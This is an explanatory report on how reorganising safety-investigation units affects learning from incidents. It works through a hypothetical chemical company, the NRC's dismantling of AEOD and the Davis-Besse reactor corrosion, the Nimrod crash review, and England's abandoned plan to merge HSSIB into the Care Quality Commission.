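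The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body that had also received a recommendation from the Board, went further than the federal rule in its 2013 guidelines on organisational change. In 2017 California began requiring its refineries to make an assessment before cutting staff or substantially increasing employees' responsibilities in areas such as operations, maintenance and safety.

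### Dividing a twelve-person unit

Suppose a chemical company has an incident-review unit of twelve people: a head, six investigators, two analysts who rank incoming reports, two engineers who check that fixes work, and a coordinator who tracks recommendations, thirty of which are open. Management wants to divide the unit equally among four teams so that investigators will be closer to the work. Operations would get three investigators. Maintenance would get two investigators and an engineer. Engineering would get the head, one investigator and the other engineer, and the quality office would get the analysts and the coordinator.

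This change belongs in category 2 under ONR's scheme because the transfers together abolish a team with a safety role. A manager might miss this by grading them as four small transfers of three people, each in category 3. The company isn't a nuclear operator but chooses to follow the scheme. It appoints a director outside the four teams as sponsor, asks an investigator from another firm to challenge the plan, and then maps the duties.

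| Duty | Who does it now | Who would do it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking reports | Analysts, who consult an investigator | Quality office | No investigator nearby to judge what could have happened |
| Investigating serious incidents | Any of the six investigators | Investigators in three teams | They would be examining their own managers' decisions |
| Demanding a written answer to a recommendation | Head of the unit | Nobody | The company's rules give this power to a post that will disappear |
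| Checking fixes | Two engineers | One in maintenance, one in engineering | Each would check their own team's work, and nobody would check operations |
| Tracking recommendations | Coordinator | Quality office | The coordinator could send reminders but would have nobody to turn to when a team ignored them |
| Attending incidents at night | The head and investigators, in turn | Nobody | The rota was never in a job description |

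The next thing to assess is working time. If leave, sickness and training take up a fifth of the year, six investigators have about 250 working weeks between them (6 × 52 × 0.8). The unit does 40 investigations a year at five weeks each, which takes 200 of those weeks. The new managers expect to use half of the investigators' time for other work, which would leave 125 weeks, enough for 25 investigations. The unit would then have no staff time for the other 15, even with every post on the new chart filled.

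Only two investigators are trained to lead an inquiry into a death, and both would join operations. Only one analyst can read the control system's logs.

The company then reviews each of the 30 recommendations. Fourteen concern one team, whose manager accepts them. Nine need two or more teams to act together. Five concern departments outside the reorganisation, including one for purchasing to warn maintenance before changing a solvent. The last two come from an investigator who has retired, and there is no record in the files of what they were meant to prevent. Sixteen of the 30 would therefore have had no obvious owner on the day of the move.

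Finally, the assessors test the plan against a scenario in which a tank overflows at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, after maintenance has postponed a repair to a part that engineering designed. They ask the people who would be involved who would go to the site, who would lead the investigation, and who could demand the maintenance manager's emails. Each team assumes that another would lead the investigation.

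These results persuade the sponsor to change the plan. The head, the coordinator and the two checking engineers will stay together as a small central office, and the other eight people will move. The sponsor sets the following conditions:

- The rules give the power to demand answers to the head of the central office, who also assigns investigators to incidents outside their own teams.
- Each team manager agrees in writing to leave investigators four-fifths of their available time for investigations, which provides 200 weeks, just enough and with nothing to spare.
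- One of the two investigators trained to lead inquiries into deaths goes to a different team, and a second analyst learns to read the logs.
- All 30 recommendations have an owner who has accepted them, and someone has interviewed the retired investigator about the last two.
- The night rota has names on it, and the new arrangement has handled a practice incident.

The company must also plan the handover of files and legal powers. The old unit continues to operate until the company has met every condition. Nobody may close a recommendation just to shorten the list before the move.

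### What to measure six months later

ONR prefers leading indicators, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, which may reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The company collects its measures for six months before the move and six months after it.

| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and near-miss reports per month | 60 | 40 |
| Typical wait for a first reply to a report | 5 days | 19 days |
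| Share of investigators' available time spent investigating | 80% | 55% |
| Investigations completed | 20 | 14 |
| Control-system alarms that somebody also reported, out of 50 chosen at random | 30 | 20 |
| The original 30 recommendations | 30 open | 12 done, 3 rejected with reasons, 15 open |

The one-third fall in reports in the first row isn't enough for a manager to claim success, because the number of reports depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. If people reported 60% of incidents before the move, 60 reports meant 100 incidents a month. Forty reports could now mean about 67 incidents if people still report 60% of them, or 100 incidents if they report only 40%.

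The alarms help to separate these explanations, because the control system records an alarm whether or not anybody reports it. The share of alarms that staff reported has fallen from 60% to 40%, which suggests that the plants are no safer and that staff report less. A drop this large in two samples of 50 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the company should repeat the check. Alarms also capture only some kinds of incident.

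Staff may have stopped reporting because they wait longer for an answer or don't know where to send the form. They may also have lost trust, because a technician who once reported a mistake to a separate unit must now tell someone who sits beside her manager. Wynen and colleagues' survey of public employees found an association between repeated reforms and silence out of fear, which is some reason to take a loss of trust seriously as a cause. Interviews, preferably by someone from outside the four teams, could help distinguish these causes.

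A rise in reports can be equally misleading, since it may mean that staff find the new investigators easier to approach, so the company shouldn't reward managers for having few reports.

The third row shows that team managers have taken more of the investigators' time than they agreed to, which is probably why the work has slowed. The sponsor can enforce the agreement, or bring some investigators back to the central office while their old working relationships still exist.

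### How well the procedure works

Even in the industry with the strictest rule, "there are still many retrospective" assessments, according to the 2025 edition of the operators' guide, which was first published in 2010. Senior managers make the change first and assess it later because they don't understand the procedure's importance or their own part in it. Assessors can still find a duty that nobody owns at that stage, but they can hardly recommend against a decision the board has already announced.

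An assessment that starts on time may still come after the important choices have been made. Managers often decide privately to remove a unit, then ask the assessors how to do it safely. ONR tries to counter this by asking to be told about planned redundancies before the legally required staff consultation begins. The operators' guide recommends comparing several options and considering whether the problem needs a reorganisation at all.

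Secrecy makes early assessment harder. The people who know most about a unit's work may lose their jobs, and a company may not want to tell them until its plans are firm. Mapping the work without them will probably miss details such as the night rota, but if they are consulted, they may exaggerate how indispensable everyone is. HSE acknowledges that emotions and agendas complicate staff evidence, and wants decision-makers to weigh it carefully and have their own objectivity challenged. A long assessment also prolongs uncertainty, and the best investigators may find other jobs before it ends.

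The procedure can also turn into paperwork. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum warns that compliance added on to ordinary business encourages people to focus on appearances, which lets hidden threats build up. An assessor can fill in every box of a mapping table without asking anyone how the work is done. One way to check for this is to search the register for proposals that an assessment delayed, altered or stopped. If there are none after several years, either the company plans unusually well or nobody takes the assessments seriously. ONR's inspectors similarly ask whether the board is willing to delay a programme when staffing or skills problems arise.

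There is little evidence that the procedure prevents accidents. Tait and Whitehead describe six accidents, from the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, and identify poor management of organisational change in all of them. They don't compare these organisations with others that reorganised just as carelessly and had no accident. Large companies reorganise so often that an investigator who looks back a few years from any accident will probably find a reorganisation, whether or not the two are connected.

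Comparing industries wouldn't settle the matter either, because nuclear operators have many other safeguards. Even an excellent record would be weak evidence of what Licence Condition 36 contributes. A fairer test would be to follow a large number of reorganisations, some with a full assessment and some with a brief one, and count the duties without an owner, overdue recommendations and investigations that nobody had time to do in each group. These failures are common enough to count within a year.

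## Splitting a central safety unit among line teams

The chemical company in the last example moved eight of its twelve reviewers into other teams and kept four together in a central office. It could also have kept all twelve together or moved them all into other teams. AI companies face a similar choice over groups such as the Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to assess dangerous capabilities in its models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has tried several arrangements since the 1970s, and its staff have written frankly about the results.

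### What each arrangement does well

The best argument for a central unit is statistical: pooling reports from every site makes a shared fault easier to detect. Suppose a company has ten plants with the same kind of valve, and each plant averages one leak every two years. A supplier then delivers faulty seals to all ten, which doubles the leak rate. An engineer at one plant raises the alarm if she sees at least two leaks in a year. If leaks happen at random, she has a 26% chance of catching the faulty seals in the first year, and she raises a false alarm in 9% of normal years. An analyst at headquarters who hears about every leak expects five in a normal year and ten with the faulty seals. If he raises the alarm at nine or more, he has a 67% chance of catching the seals in the first year, and he raises a false alarm in only 7% of normal years.

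That advantage depends on the plants reporting their leaks. If they report only 40% of them, he expects to hear of two in a normal year and four with the faulty seals. He can keep false alarms at about the same rate by acting only when five or more are reported, but his chance of detecting the faulty seals drops to 37%.

The analyst also doesn't know why the seals fail. A specialist in the maintenance team can take one apart, hear from the fitters that the new ones feel softer, and schedule replacements for the next shutdown. She doesn't have to write a report and hope somebody reads it. *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report* (Ader, Barker and colleagues, 2003) describes NRC inspectors who found headquarters' studies of equipment failures useful but had no time to extract what they needed from such long documents. Some kept their own folders of past incidents instead. People are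 also more likely to accept a remedy from a colleague than from an outsider.

A central unit is better placed to notice a fault that many teams share, while specialists inside the teams are better placed to explain it and get it fixed. An organisation that wants both has to pay for some overlap, which is an obvious target when managers look for savings.

### Why the NRC created a central office

On 28 March 1979, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Investigators found that almost identical sequences of events had begun at two other plants, at Beznau in Switzerland in 1974 and in 1977 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a similar reactor. Callan (1998), in *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities*, recounts that the NRC didn't learn of the Swiss event until after the accident. It had analysed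 the Davis-Besse event, but not thoroughly, and had no effective way to pass the lesson to the operator of Three Mile Island.

The NRC's predecessor set up an office in 1972 to evaluate reports from reactor operators, but the NRC dismantled it in a reorganisation three years later. In 1978, congressional auditors warned that the agency had no systematic way of learning from those reports. The Three Mile Island accident happened before the NRC had acted on the warning.

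The staff who planned a replacement agreed that it should be a full-time group but disagreed about where to put it. Placing it near the people who would use its findings would give it more influence but could compromise its judgement. The agency's executive director recommended the reactor regulation office, which licensed the plants. In July 1979 the commissioners who head the NRC instead approved a separate group reporting to the executive director, which became the Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data (AEOD). They also told the other offices to keep some capacity to analyse events themselves, deliberately accepting the duplication.

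AEOD collected event reports from all the plants, studied faults that several plants shared, and maintained databases of equipment failures. For serious events, its analysts estimated how much the risk of an accident had risen. Its annual report also described how NRC staff had responded to incident investigations, according to NRC's *Sources of Information Previously Published in the AEOD Annual Report* (1999). In effect, the report included a public list of open recommendations.

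### How the NRC divided it

By 1998 most of AEOD's staff worked on emergency response and technical training, which the office had taken on in 1987. Callan, then executive director, argued that the reasons for a separate office had weakened. Event reports had improved, and more inspectors were working permanently at the plants. The industry had founded its own body for studying incidents, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979. The other NRC offices were also doing more analysis than twenty years earlier.

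Callan wanted to keep AEOD's work while reducing overheads. His plan reassigned every continuing task, and AEOD formally agreed to it. The closure also fitted a wider streamlining at the NRC, which announced a cut in senior executive posts from 199 to 174 (NRC, 1998).

| Work | New home | Posts in fiscal 1999 | Posts in fiscal 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term studies, trends, risk analysis and databases | Research office | 30 | 24 |
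| First review of event reports; reporting rules | Reactor regulation office | 3 | 3 |
| Database of incidents with nuclear materials | Nuclear materials office | 1 | 1 |
| Committee that reviews proposed requirements | Executive director | 1 | 1 |
| Emergency response and incident investigation | A separate group under the executive director | 25, plus 5 in the regions | 21, plus 5 in the regions |
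| Technical training | Human resources office | 28 | 26 |

Callan expected the reorganisation itself to save about ten posts. The research office, which took over most of the work of learning from incidents, would lose a fifth of the transferred posts within a year. The plan also ended general studies of incidents involving nuclear materials.

The commissioners approved the plan in December 1998, on conditions recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998). The work had to remain independent of licensing, and the analysts who studied reactor events had to have a direct route to the director of research for urgent safety issues. After 12 months, the staff were to suggest any further efficiencies.

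The NRC abolished AEOD in March 1999, about five months after Callan proposed it. He had urged speed to avoid losing anxious staff, but the short schedule left little time to rewrite the rules that explained how the tasks fitted together.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped sideways. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place. Cooling water had leaked through the crack, and the boric acid that operators add to the water to control the nuclear reaction had eaten away the steel. The cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches and reached through to a thin stainless-steel lining. The lining had been holding back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which it was not designed to do.

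The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed that September, concludes that the damage was preventable and gives three reasons why nobody prevented it. The NRC, the operator and the industry had not adequately reviewed and followed up earlier incidents. The operator had not made sure safety problems received enough attention. The NRC had failed to put together what it knew about the plant.

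Much of the information was already available. Operators had reported corrosion from leaking cooling water for more than 30 years. Tests had shown that boric acid solution could corrode about four inches of steel a year, but few NRC staff knew about the tests. Most of the people involved assumed the acid would dry into harmless crystals on the hot lid.

The task force's analysis shows the kind of pattern a central unit can find. It collected reports from 73 reactors for the years 1986 to 2002. Fifteen documents concerned leaks around the mechanisms that move the control rods, and nine of those came from reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of the Davis-Besse reactor. The company's reactors made up less than a tenth of the sample, so an even spread would have produced one or two such documents. However, the task force knew what to look for, which makes such a pattern much easier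 to find.

### What the NRC found after dividing the work

The NRC task force found that the agency generally no longer looked for trends in equipment failures or drew lessons from them. The research office still produced studies, but it seldom started one unless the reactor regulation office asked. Licensing staff therefore had a large say in which questions the researchers examined, which was a serious weakness because the commissioners had wanted this work to stay independent of licensing.

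Ader and colleagues, a second group of NRC staff, then spent much of 2003 examining how the agency learned from incidents. They interviewed staff and managers from every technical branch at headquarters and from each region. They found all the necessary tasks on the organisation chart, and most people understood their own part. The main weakness was that nobody was responsible for coordinating the work. The agency's directive on the subject dated from 1997 and still described AEOD's duties, because nobody had taken over the job of updating it.

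In 1998, for example, NRC staff proposed ending a dedicated review of the reports that operators must file after significant events, because the review found little that others missed. Regional staff and the headquarters managers assigned to each plant would read the reports instead. Five years later, the regional staff were mostly checking the reports for accuracy and for problems at the plant concerned, while the headquarters managers didn't know that anyone expected them to look for wider patterns. Each group had a reasonable view of its own job, but nobody was comparing all the reports.

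The research office's studies lost influence in a similar way. Its staff had stopped making specific recommendations after critics objected that this was the licensing offices' responsibility. But the reactor regulation office assigned reports for action only if they contained a recommendation. Ader and colleagues followed five research reports from the previous two years and found that none had received formal follow-up, although a staff member had independently used one when writing a notice on fire protection.

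Staff handling urgent events and staff doing long-term studies often didn't know what the other group was working on. The agency was producing only about one general study of reactor safety a year. Former AEOD staff told the task force that the cuts had fallen mainly on evaluation, which meant deciding what the data meant. They may have been partial to their old office, but colleagues from elsewhere in the agency also wanted more evaluation.

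Working notes in NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) compare more than 80 posts in AEOD with 2.5 posts for operating experience in the research office. Over half of AEOD's posts were in training and emergency response, which the agency kept, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the loss of staff.

The commissioners had asked for a review after 12 months, and the human resources office completed one in June 2000. It considered efficiency but not whether the new arrangement supported learning from incidents as well as the commissioners expected. Reviews in 1994 and 1998 had also concentrated on efficiency, though the 1994 review noted that overlap could be useful because a second group might notice an event that the first had mishandled.

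### The clearinghouse

Ader and colleagues didn't propose bringing AEOD back, and their instructions excluded questions about which office should house the work. They recommended a clearinghouse, a single group that would receive incident information from the whole agency while other offices continued to do most of the analysis. The clearinghouse would:

- screen incoming reports, including operators' event reports, inspection findings and reports from abroad;
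- send each one to the specialists who needed it;
- track decisions and follow-up until the work was complete;
- help turn long studies into guidance that inspectors could use;
- run a website and arrange regular meetings between the groups, for example daily to screen reports and weekly to coordinate work.

A senior manager would coordinate the whole programme and have it assessed periodically. The design kept specialists in the line offices, and somebody would again see reports from every plant. The clearinghouse would have less independence than AEOD had. Although it had a coordinating role, the line offices would still decide what to do about a finding.

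Borchardt, Strosnider and Caldwell, the three managers who had supervised the task force, sent its report to those offices in January 2004. In a covering memo with the same title (Borchardt, Strosnider and Caldwell, 2004), they asked the reactor regulation and research offices to work out the details, schedule and staffing together. This made the offices more likely to accept the result, but it left the design of the remedy to the people whose lack of coordination had caused the problem. The NRC released its *Plan for Implementing Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Recommendations* (2004) that May.

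### How much blame the closure deserves

Most of the missed opportunities at Davis-Besse came before AEOD closed, so the cavity is hard to blame on the closure, even though it was discovered three years afterwards.

| Year | Missed opportunity | Did AEOD exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Boric acid damages the reactor lids at two other plants, and the lesson fades | Yes |
| 1991 | The NRC writes an inspection procedure for boric acid corrosion, which it never uses at Davis-Besse | Yes |
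| 1993 | The NRC accepts the industry's view that inspectors would find a leaking nozzle before serious damage occurred | Yes |
| 1996 | The operator could have detected the cracking and leakage from about this time | Yes |
| 2000 | An NRC inspector at the plant learns of deposits on the lid but doesn't tell his supervisor | No |
| 2001 | The NRC cancels the 1991 procedure because inspectors rarely used it | No |

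AEOD existed for about half of the six years in which the leak could have been found. Even while AEOD was open, the agency had not always warned plants promptly. The agency issued no general notices about boric acid between 1998 and 2000, but it had issued only two from 1989 to 1994, when several relevant leaks occurred.

The divided agency did make one important connection between plants. In 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to examine their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring, and the NRC began preparing an order to close the plant. The two sides compromised on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002, and the inspection that followed led to the discovery of the cavity.

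The closure therefore deserves a small share of the blame for Davis-Besse. It removed a group that might have noticed the pattern between 1999 and 2001, but that group had not prevented the problem in the preceding years. The operator deserves much more of the blame because it repeatedly postponed repairs and left acid deposits on the lid. The evidence is stronger that the closure damaged the agency's general ability to learn, because it comes from what both task forces found across many kinds of incident. But much of that damage came from dividing AEOD's work carelessly, since the NRC could have named a coordinator and rewritten the directive without keeping AEOD.

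### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board (Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The defence secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and the Nimrod Review was published in October 2009. It was not a statutory inquiry, and Haddon-Cave worked in Ministry of Defence premises with some staff on loan from the ministry. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, nevertheless considers the review's independence beyond doubt because of its conclusions and because it named the people responsible.

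Haddon-Cave argued that the ministry had weakened its system for keeping aircraft safe to fly through years of cuts and reorganisation that began with a defence review in 1998. The ministry merged the three armed services' support organisations into larger joint bodies. It also moved work from groups organised by specialisms such as engineering to project teams that each looked after one type of aircraft, and it transferred more work to contractors. The new logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20% over five years. In Haddon-Cave's account, managers focused on the savings and the changes, and responsibility for airworthiness was spread across so many people that it was hard to say who held it.

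The Nimrod's project team had to produce a safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe. The team relied heavily on the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the finished document did not identify the danger that fuel could reach a very hot pipe. As at Davis-Besse, the hazard was older than the reorganisation, and it had been in the design for decades. But the reorganisation is more closely connected to the accident than it was at Davis-Besse, because the failed check took place inside the new structure, under managers with other priorities. The danger might also have gone unnoticed under the old structure, as it had for many years.

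The review made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. In response, the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate safety across all military flying, separately from the people who bought and operated the aircraft. The project teams still did the detailed work on their own aircraft but now had to satisfy a central regulator.

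### Holding a divided function together

Both organisations had made people responsible for parts of the function, but no one was clearly responsible for all of it. A divided function needs one named owner, whose post is written into the organisation's rules and who must look for problems that fall between teams. Ader and colleagues wanted dedicated people whom managers could not reassign to the "problems of the day". The group that planned AEOD in 1979 was also concerned about such reassignment.

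The owner needs a shared incident record, but it doesn't have to be a single database. The NRC had 12 databases and more than 40 types of document about reactor incidents, and Ader and colleagues thought the specialised databases worked well for the purposes their users had designed them to serve. They wanted a common way to access them, and one group that saw everything important. During their review, one member received emails about decaying underground cables that nobody had sent to the group responsible for screening. A good database would not have helped, because staff had no clear procedure for forwarding such emails.

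Finally, the teams need a forum whose decisions bind them all. A 1980 inquiry into Three Mile Island warned that AEOD might become "another isolated outpost within the staff" unless it could make other offices consider its recommendations and answer them by a deadline. A divided function needs this power even more, because its findings often require action from a team that had no part in the investigation. NASA's technical authority, for example, lets engineers outside a project withhold approval on technical grounds.

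The forum should also be able to demand information. NRC staff once learned that a type of pressure sensor might be faulty, but how much the fault mattered depended on where each plant had installed the sensor. They struggled to get that information from the plants without first showing that the problem was important. A forum of senior managers could have resolved this by ordering a quick survey.

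None of this requires a large central office. By 2003 reactor operators were filing fewer than 400 event reports a year, down from more than 2,000. Nobody was comparing the reports, though doing so would have meant reading about eight a week.

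## Moving an investigator into a regulator

When the NRC closed AEOD, its commissioners insisted that the analysts remain independent of the office that licensed reactors. In 2025 England's government accepted a proposal to do the opposite and move the national patient-safety investigator into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects and rates hospitals and other care providers and can prosecute them. The investigator depends on staff admitting mistakes, and the CQC can punish their employers. Ministers dropped the plan in October 2026 before anyone had moved, so the evidence about the merger consists mostly of predictions, though some came from the people who would have had to run it.

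### How England came to have two investigators

The National Patient Safety Agency collected incident reports from across the English health service until 2012, when ministers closed it and gave its main safety work to the body that became NHS England. The health service still had no equivalent of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which investigates fatal crashes and is separate from the airlines' regulator. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, told a committee of MPs in May 2026 that he had wanted one because other industries seemed much better at learning from accidents, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

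The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch opened in 2017 inside an existing NHS body. A witness from that body told the UK Parliament's *Joint Committee on the Draft Health Service Safety Investigations Bill* that the body itself thought the branch should be independent. The Health and Care Act 2022 provided for a separate public body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which replaced the branch in October 2023. HSSIB has about 50 staff and can investigate safety incidents in NHS and private health care in England.

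HSSIB did not inherit the old branch's programme of investigating individual maternity cases. In January 2022, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) announced a separate health authority for the programme. DHSC later decided that having the CQC host it would be more streamlined, as it explained in a letter published by UK Parliament. From 2023, England's maternity safety investigators were therefore part of the regulator, while HSSIB was separate from it.

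### What happens to a witness's evidence

Protected disclosure is a legal rule that limits what a safety investigator may do with the evidence it collects. HSSIB explains that evidence from its investigations must stay within the organisation and is not admissible in regulatory or legal proceedings. Health staff usually call this a "safe space". Hunt illustrated it for the committee with a surgeon whose patient has died:

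1. An HSSIB investigator interviews the surgeon. HSSIB has legal powers to enter the hospital and demand documents, but it needs the surgeon's trust to learn that he had gone to bed late and was tired that morning.
2. Investigators at HSSIB may use what he said. They may not pass it to his employer or to the CQC, even if it reveals a breach of regulations.
3. HSSIB publishes what it has learned, for example about how hospitals could stop surgeons from arriving at work exhausted. Its report doesn't name him or the hospital.
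4. HSSIB considers whether an exception applies. Rosie Benneyworth, its interim chief executive, told the committee that she can release evidence of criminal liability or a significant regulatory breach. Her staff discuss such cases fairly often but set a very high bar for disclosure.
5. Someone who still wants the evidence can go to court. After an aircraft crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police asked the High Court for evidence held by the air accident investigators. Carl Macrae, who studies safety at the University of Nottingham, told the committee that the court refused because witnesses would be less willing to speak in future.

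The rule assures the surgeon that what he tells investigators won't be used to build a case against him, but it doesn't give him immunity. The CQC can still inspect the hospital, and his managers can still question him themselves. Hunt said hospitals often respond to a breach by simply dismissing the person who committed it. A midwife might also worry that her account could lead the regulator to close her unit.

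Patients use the protection too. Benneyworth said some fear their treatment will suffer if the hospital learns they have talked. Macrae pointed out that the protection also covers regulators' staff, including the CQC's own, who may know that an inspection has missed something.

### The case for the merger

Wes Streeting, then health secretary, asked Penny Dash, who chairs NHS England, to examine six organisations with a role in patient safety, including HSSIB and the CQC. Her *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (DHSC, 2025) appeared in July 2025, and she sent it to MPs again a year later as *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Dr Penny Dash, Chair, NHS England (HB109)* (2026).

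Dash argues that ministers in England usually respond to scandals by ordering an inquiry. The inquiry often recommends a new organisation, which then makes more recommendations. By her count, about 40 organisations have a formal role in the quality of care, not including the CQC or those that provide or pay for care. Thirty inquiries over 30 years had produced more than 1,400 recommendations, and maternity reviews alone had produced over 450 in five years. Most had no estimate of cost or benefit. Hospitals then moved clinical staff into supervisory posts to check that their colleagues were complying.

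She also thought the focus on safety had drawn attention away from whether patients got effective treatment. She cited an estimate that about 82,000 people in England and Wales died from preventable conditions in 2022. By comparison, the UK might have had 780 fewer deaths from unsafe care that year if it had matched the best-performing tenth of wealthy countries. The gap helps to explain why she didn't want to keep adding safety bodies, although the two figures measure different things and the health service can't prevent all of the 82,000 deaths.

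Dash argued that HSSIB had broadened its work from specific incidents of severe harm to general recommendations about the system. She wanted hospitals to keep doing most investigations because they could start quickly and had the relevant expertise. HSSIB would become a specialist unit that ministers could call on instead of commissioning another inquiry. It would move to the CQC as a "discrete branch" and agree the scope of its investigations with DHSC through the National Quality Board, a committee of national health leaders. The board would also keep a register of recommendations from all sources, decide which mattered most and check whether anyone had carried them out.

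DHSC expected investigators to have more influence inside the regulator. Its fact sheet on the legislation, *Health Bill* (2026), says that care providers would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator, and that investigators and inspectors would learn from each other. In the debate on the merger, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026), health minister Karin Smyth told MPs that isolation had made HSSIB less effective. Labour MP Sojan Joseph added that the CQC could use its access to records to monitor whether each hospital improved after an incident.

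Opponents of the merger supported much of this diagnosis. Hunt agreed that England produces far more recommendations than it implements, and said those from HSSIB had often led to little change. Benneyworth agreed that the system was cluttered and welcomed a stronger National Quality Board.

However, HSSIB added little to the clutter. Benneyworth said it had made 37 recommendations between its launch and March 2026, or about 15 a year, all to national organisations. Greater prominence among hospitals would therefore be of limited use unless HSSIB also started making recommendations to them. Benneyworth also credited one recommendation, about aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), with saving 300 lives a year.

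The merger wouldn't obviously have reduced the number of recommendations either, since the investigators were supposed to continue their work. Any reduction would have come from the National Quality Board's filtering, which didn't require HSSIB to move. Hunt proposed giving the board six months to accept or reject each recommendation and, if it accepted one, to name who would carry it out and by when. That would directly address the problem of open recommendations.

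Dash and Benneyworth disagreed about whether the roles of HSSIB and the CQC overlapped. Dash told the committee that learning suffered when different bodies held different information about the same problems. Benneyworth replied that HSSIB investigates safety risks, which also exist in good hospitals, while the CQC looks for poor performance. She said the CQC already told HSSIB about emerging risks. Bernard Jenkin, a Conservative MP who had chaired the committee that first proposed HSSIB, rejected the claim that HSSIB had outgrown its remit, saying Parliament had created it to make recommendations about the system.

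### A discrete unit inside the CQC

The government's Health Bill, introduced in May 2026, would have abolished HSSIB and transferred its investigations, legal powers and training work to the CQC. It also provided for HSSIB's staff, property and unfinished legal business to move. These provisions covered many of the things that organisations lose in a careless transfer, but the main difficulty was independence.

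The bill kept protected disclosure, with the boundary around the investigation unit instead of a separate organisation. CQC employees outside the unit could not see its protected evidence unless a legal exception applied. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Who might want the evidence | With HSSIB as a separate body | With a discrete unit in the CQC |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigators | May use it | May use it |
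| The witness's employer | May not see it | May not see it |
| CQC inspectors | May not see it unless an exception applies | May not see it unless an exception applies, although they share an employer with the investigators |
| The board in charge | Is responsible only for the investigator | Is responsible for both the investigators and the inspectors |
| A court | May have to decide between HSSIB and whoever wants the evidence | May have to decide between two parts of the CQC |

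The witness would have had nearly the same formal protection as before, but the people keeping the witness's information secret would have worked for the organisation with the strongest reason to want it.

### Why the CQC objected

In written evidence to the Commons Health and Social Care Committee, quoted in Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*, the CQC said its investigators would hold information that its regulators didn't know about. It called this a "potential risk to patient safety on which we cannot take action". It also said its board would be accountable for the investigations without being able to oversee them fully.

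Suppose a midwife tells an investigator that her unit often leaves one person in charge of two delivery rooms, which breaks the rules. The investigator judges that this does not meet the threshold for disclosure, and a month later a CQC inspector rates the unit "good". If a baby then dies, the CQC would have to explain why it gave that rating when the unit's own staff knew the unit was breaking the rules.

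Even while HSSIB is separate, its investigators may know things about a hospital that the hospital's inspectors don't. Parliament accepted this so that investigators could learn what witnesses would otherwise hide. The merger would not have made the inspectors less informed, but it would have made one board answerable for both what the investigators knew and what the inspectors failed to do. That board would have been under constant pressure to weaken the separation between the two groups, especially after a death.

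The CQC also feared that its regulators might ask a court to admit an investigation report as evidence while its investigators tried to keep the report out (Patient Safety Learning, 2026, summarising a report by *Health Service Journal*). Hunt thought the regulators might have a legal duty to seek such information. The CQC said it would keep working on the problem but had not yet found an arrangement that completely resolved it.

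The CQC's objections deserve extra weight because it stood to gain staff and powers from the merger. But they may also reflect a struggling organisation's reluctance to take on more work.

### Trust, criticism and choice of subject

A legal barrier works only if witnesses trust it. Benneyworth said people often tell HSSIB things they say they would not tell a regulator. She thought even an email from a CQC address would lead to a different conversation. Members of a network of patient-safety managers also doubted whether staff would keep trusting the protections, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026).

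A loss of trust would matter more in investigations that need several people to be frank. Suppose an investigator needs five people to each describe a different part of what happened, and each has a 90% chance of being frank. If they decide independently, all five will be frank in 59% of investigations. If the merger lowered each person's chance to 80%, that share would fall to 33%. But if any one of the five could reveal the whole problem, the same loss of trust would make almost no difference. Nobody knows how much less frank people would have been after the merger, and the warnings came largely from people who already opposed it.

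HSSIB can investigate the CQC and make recommendations to it, but Benneyworth told MPs that this would become very difficult from inside the regulator, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*. Helen Morgan, a Liberal Democrat MP, gave the example of the Shrewsbury and Telford hospital trust, which the CQC had rated "good" while serious failings in maternity care continued. An investigator inside the CQC would have had to criticise its own employer's judgement to explain that rating. When MPs asked Dash about such a conflict, she replied that the two organisations were complementary. She also saw limits to the comparison with aviation, because air accident investigators often look for a specific technical fault, while many problems in health care are broader.

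HSSIB's freedom to choose its subjects was also in doubt. Smyth said the CQC would decide what to investigate and that the health secretary would keep an existing power to order particular investigations. But the health secretary was expected to direct "the vast majority" of topics, according to the government's impact assessment, as quoted by an opposition MP in the TheyWorkForYou record. The National Quality Board would also give the unit "clear direction", and Macrae noted that the leaders of the CQC and the health service would run that board. Those leaders could have steered investigators away from their own mistakes, even without access to protected interviews.

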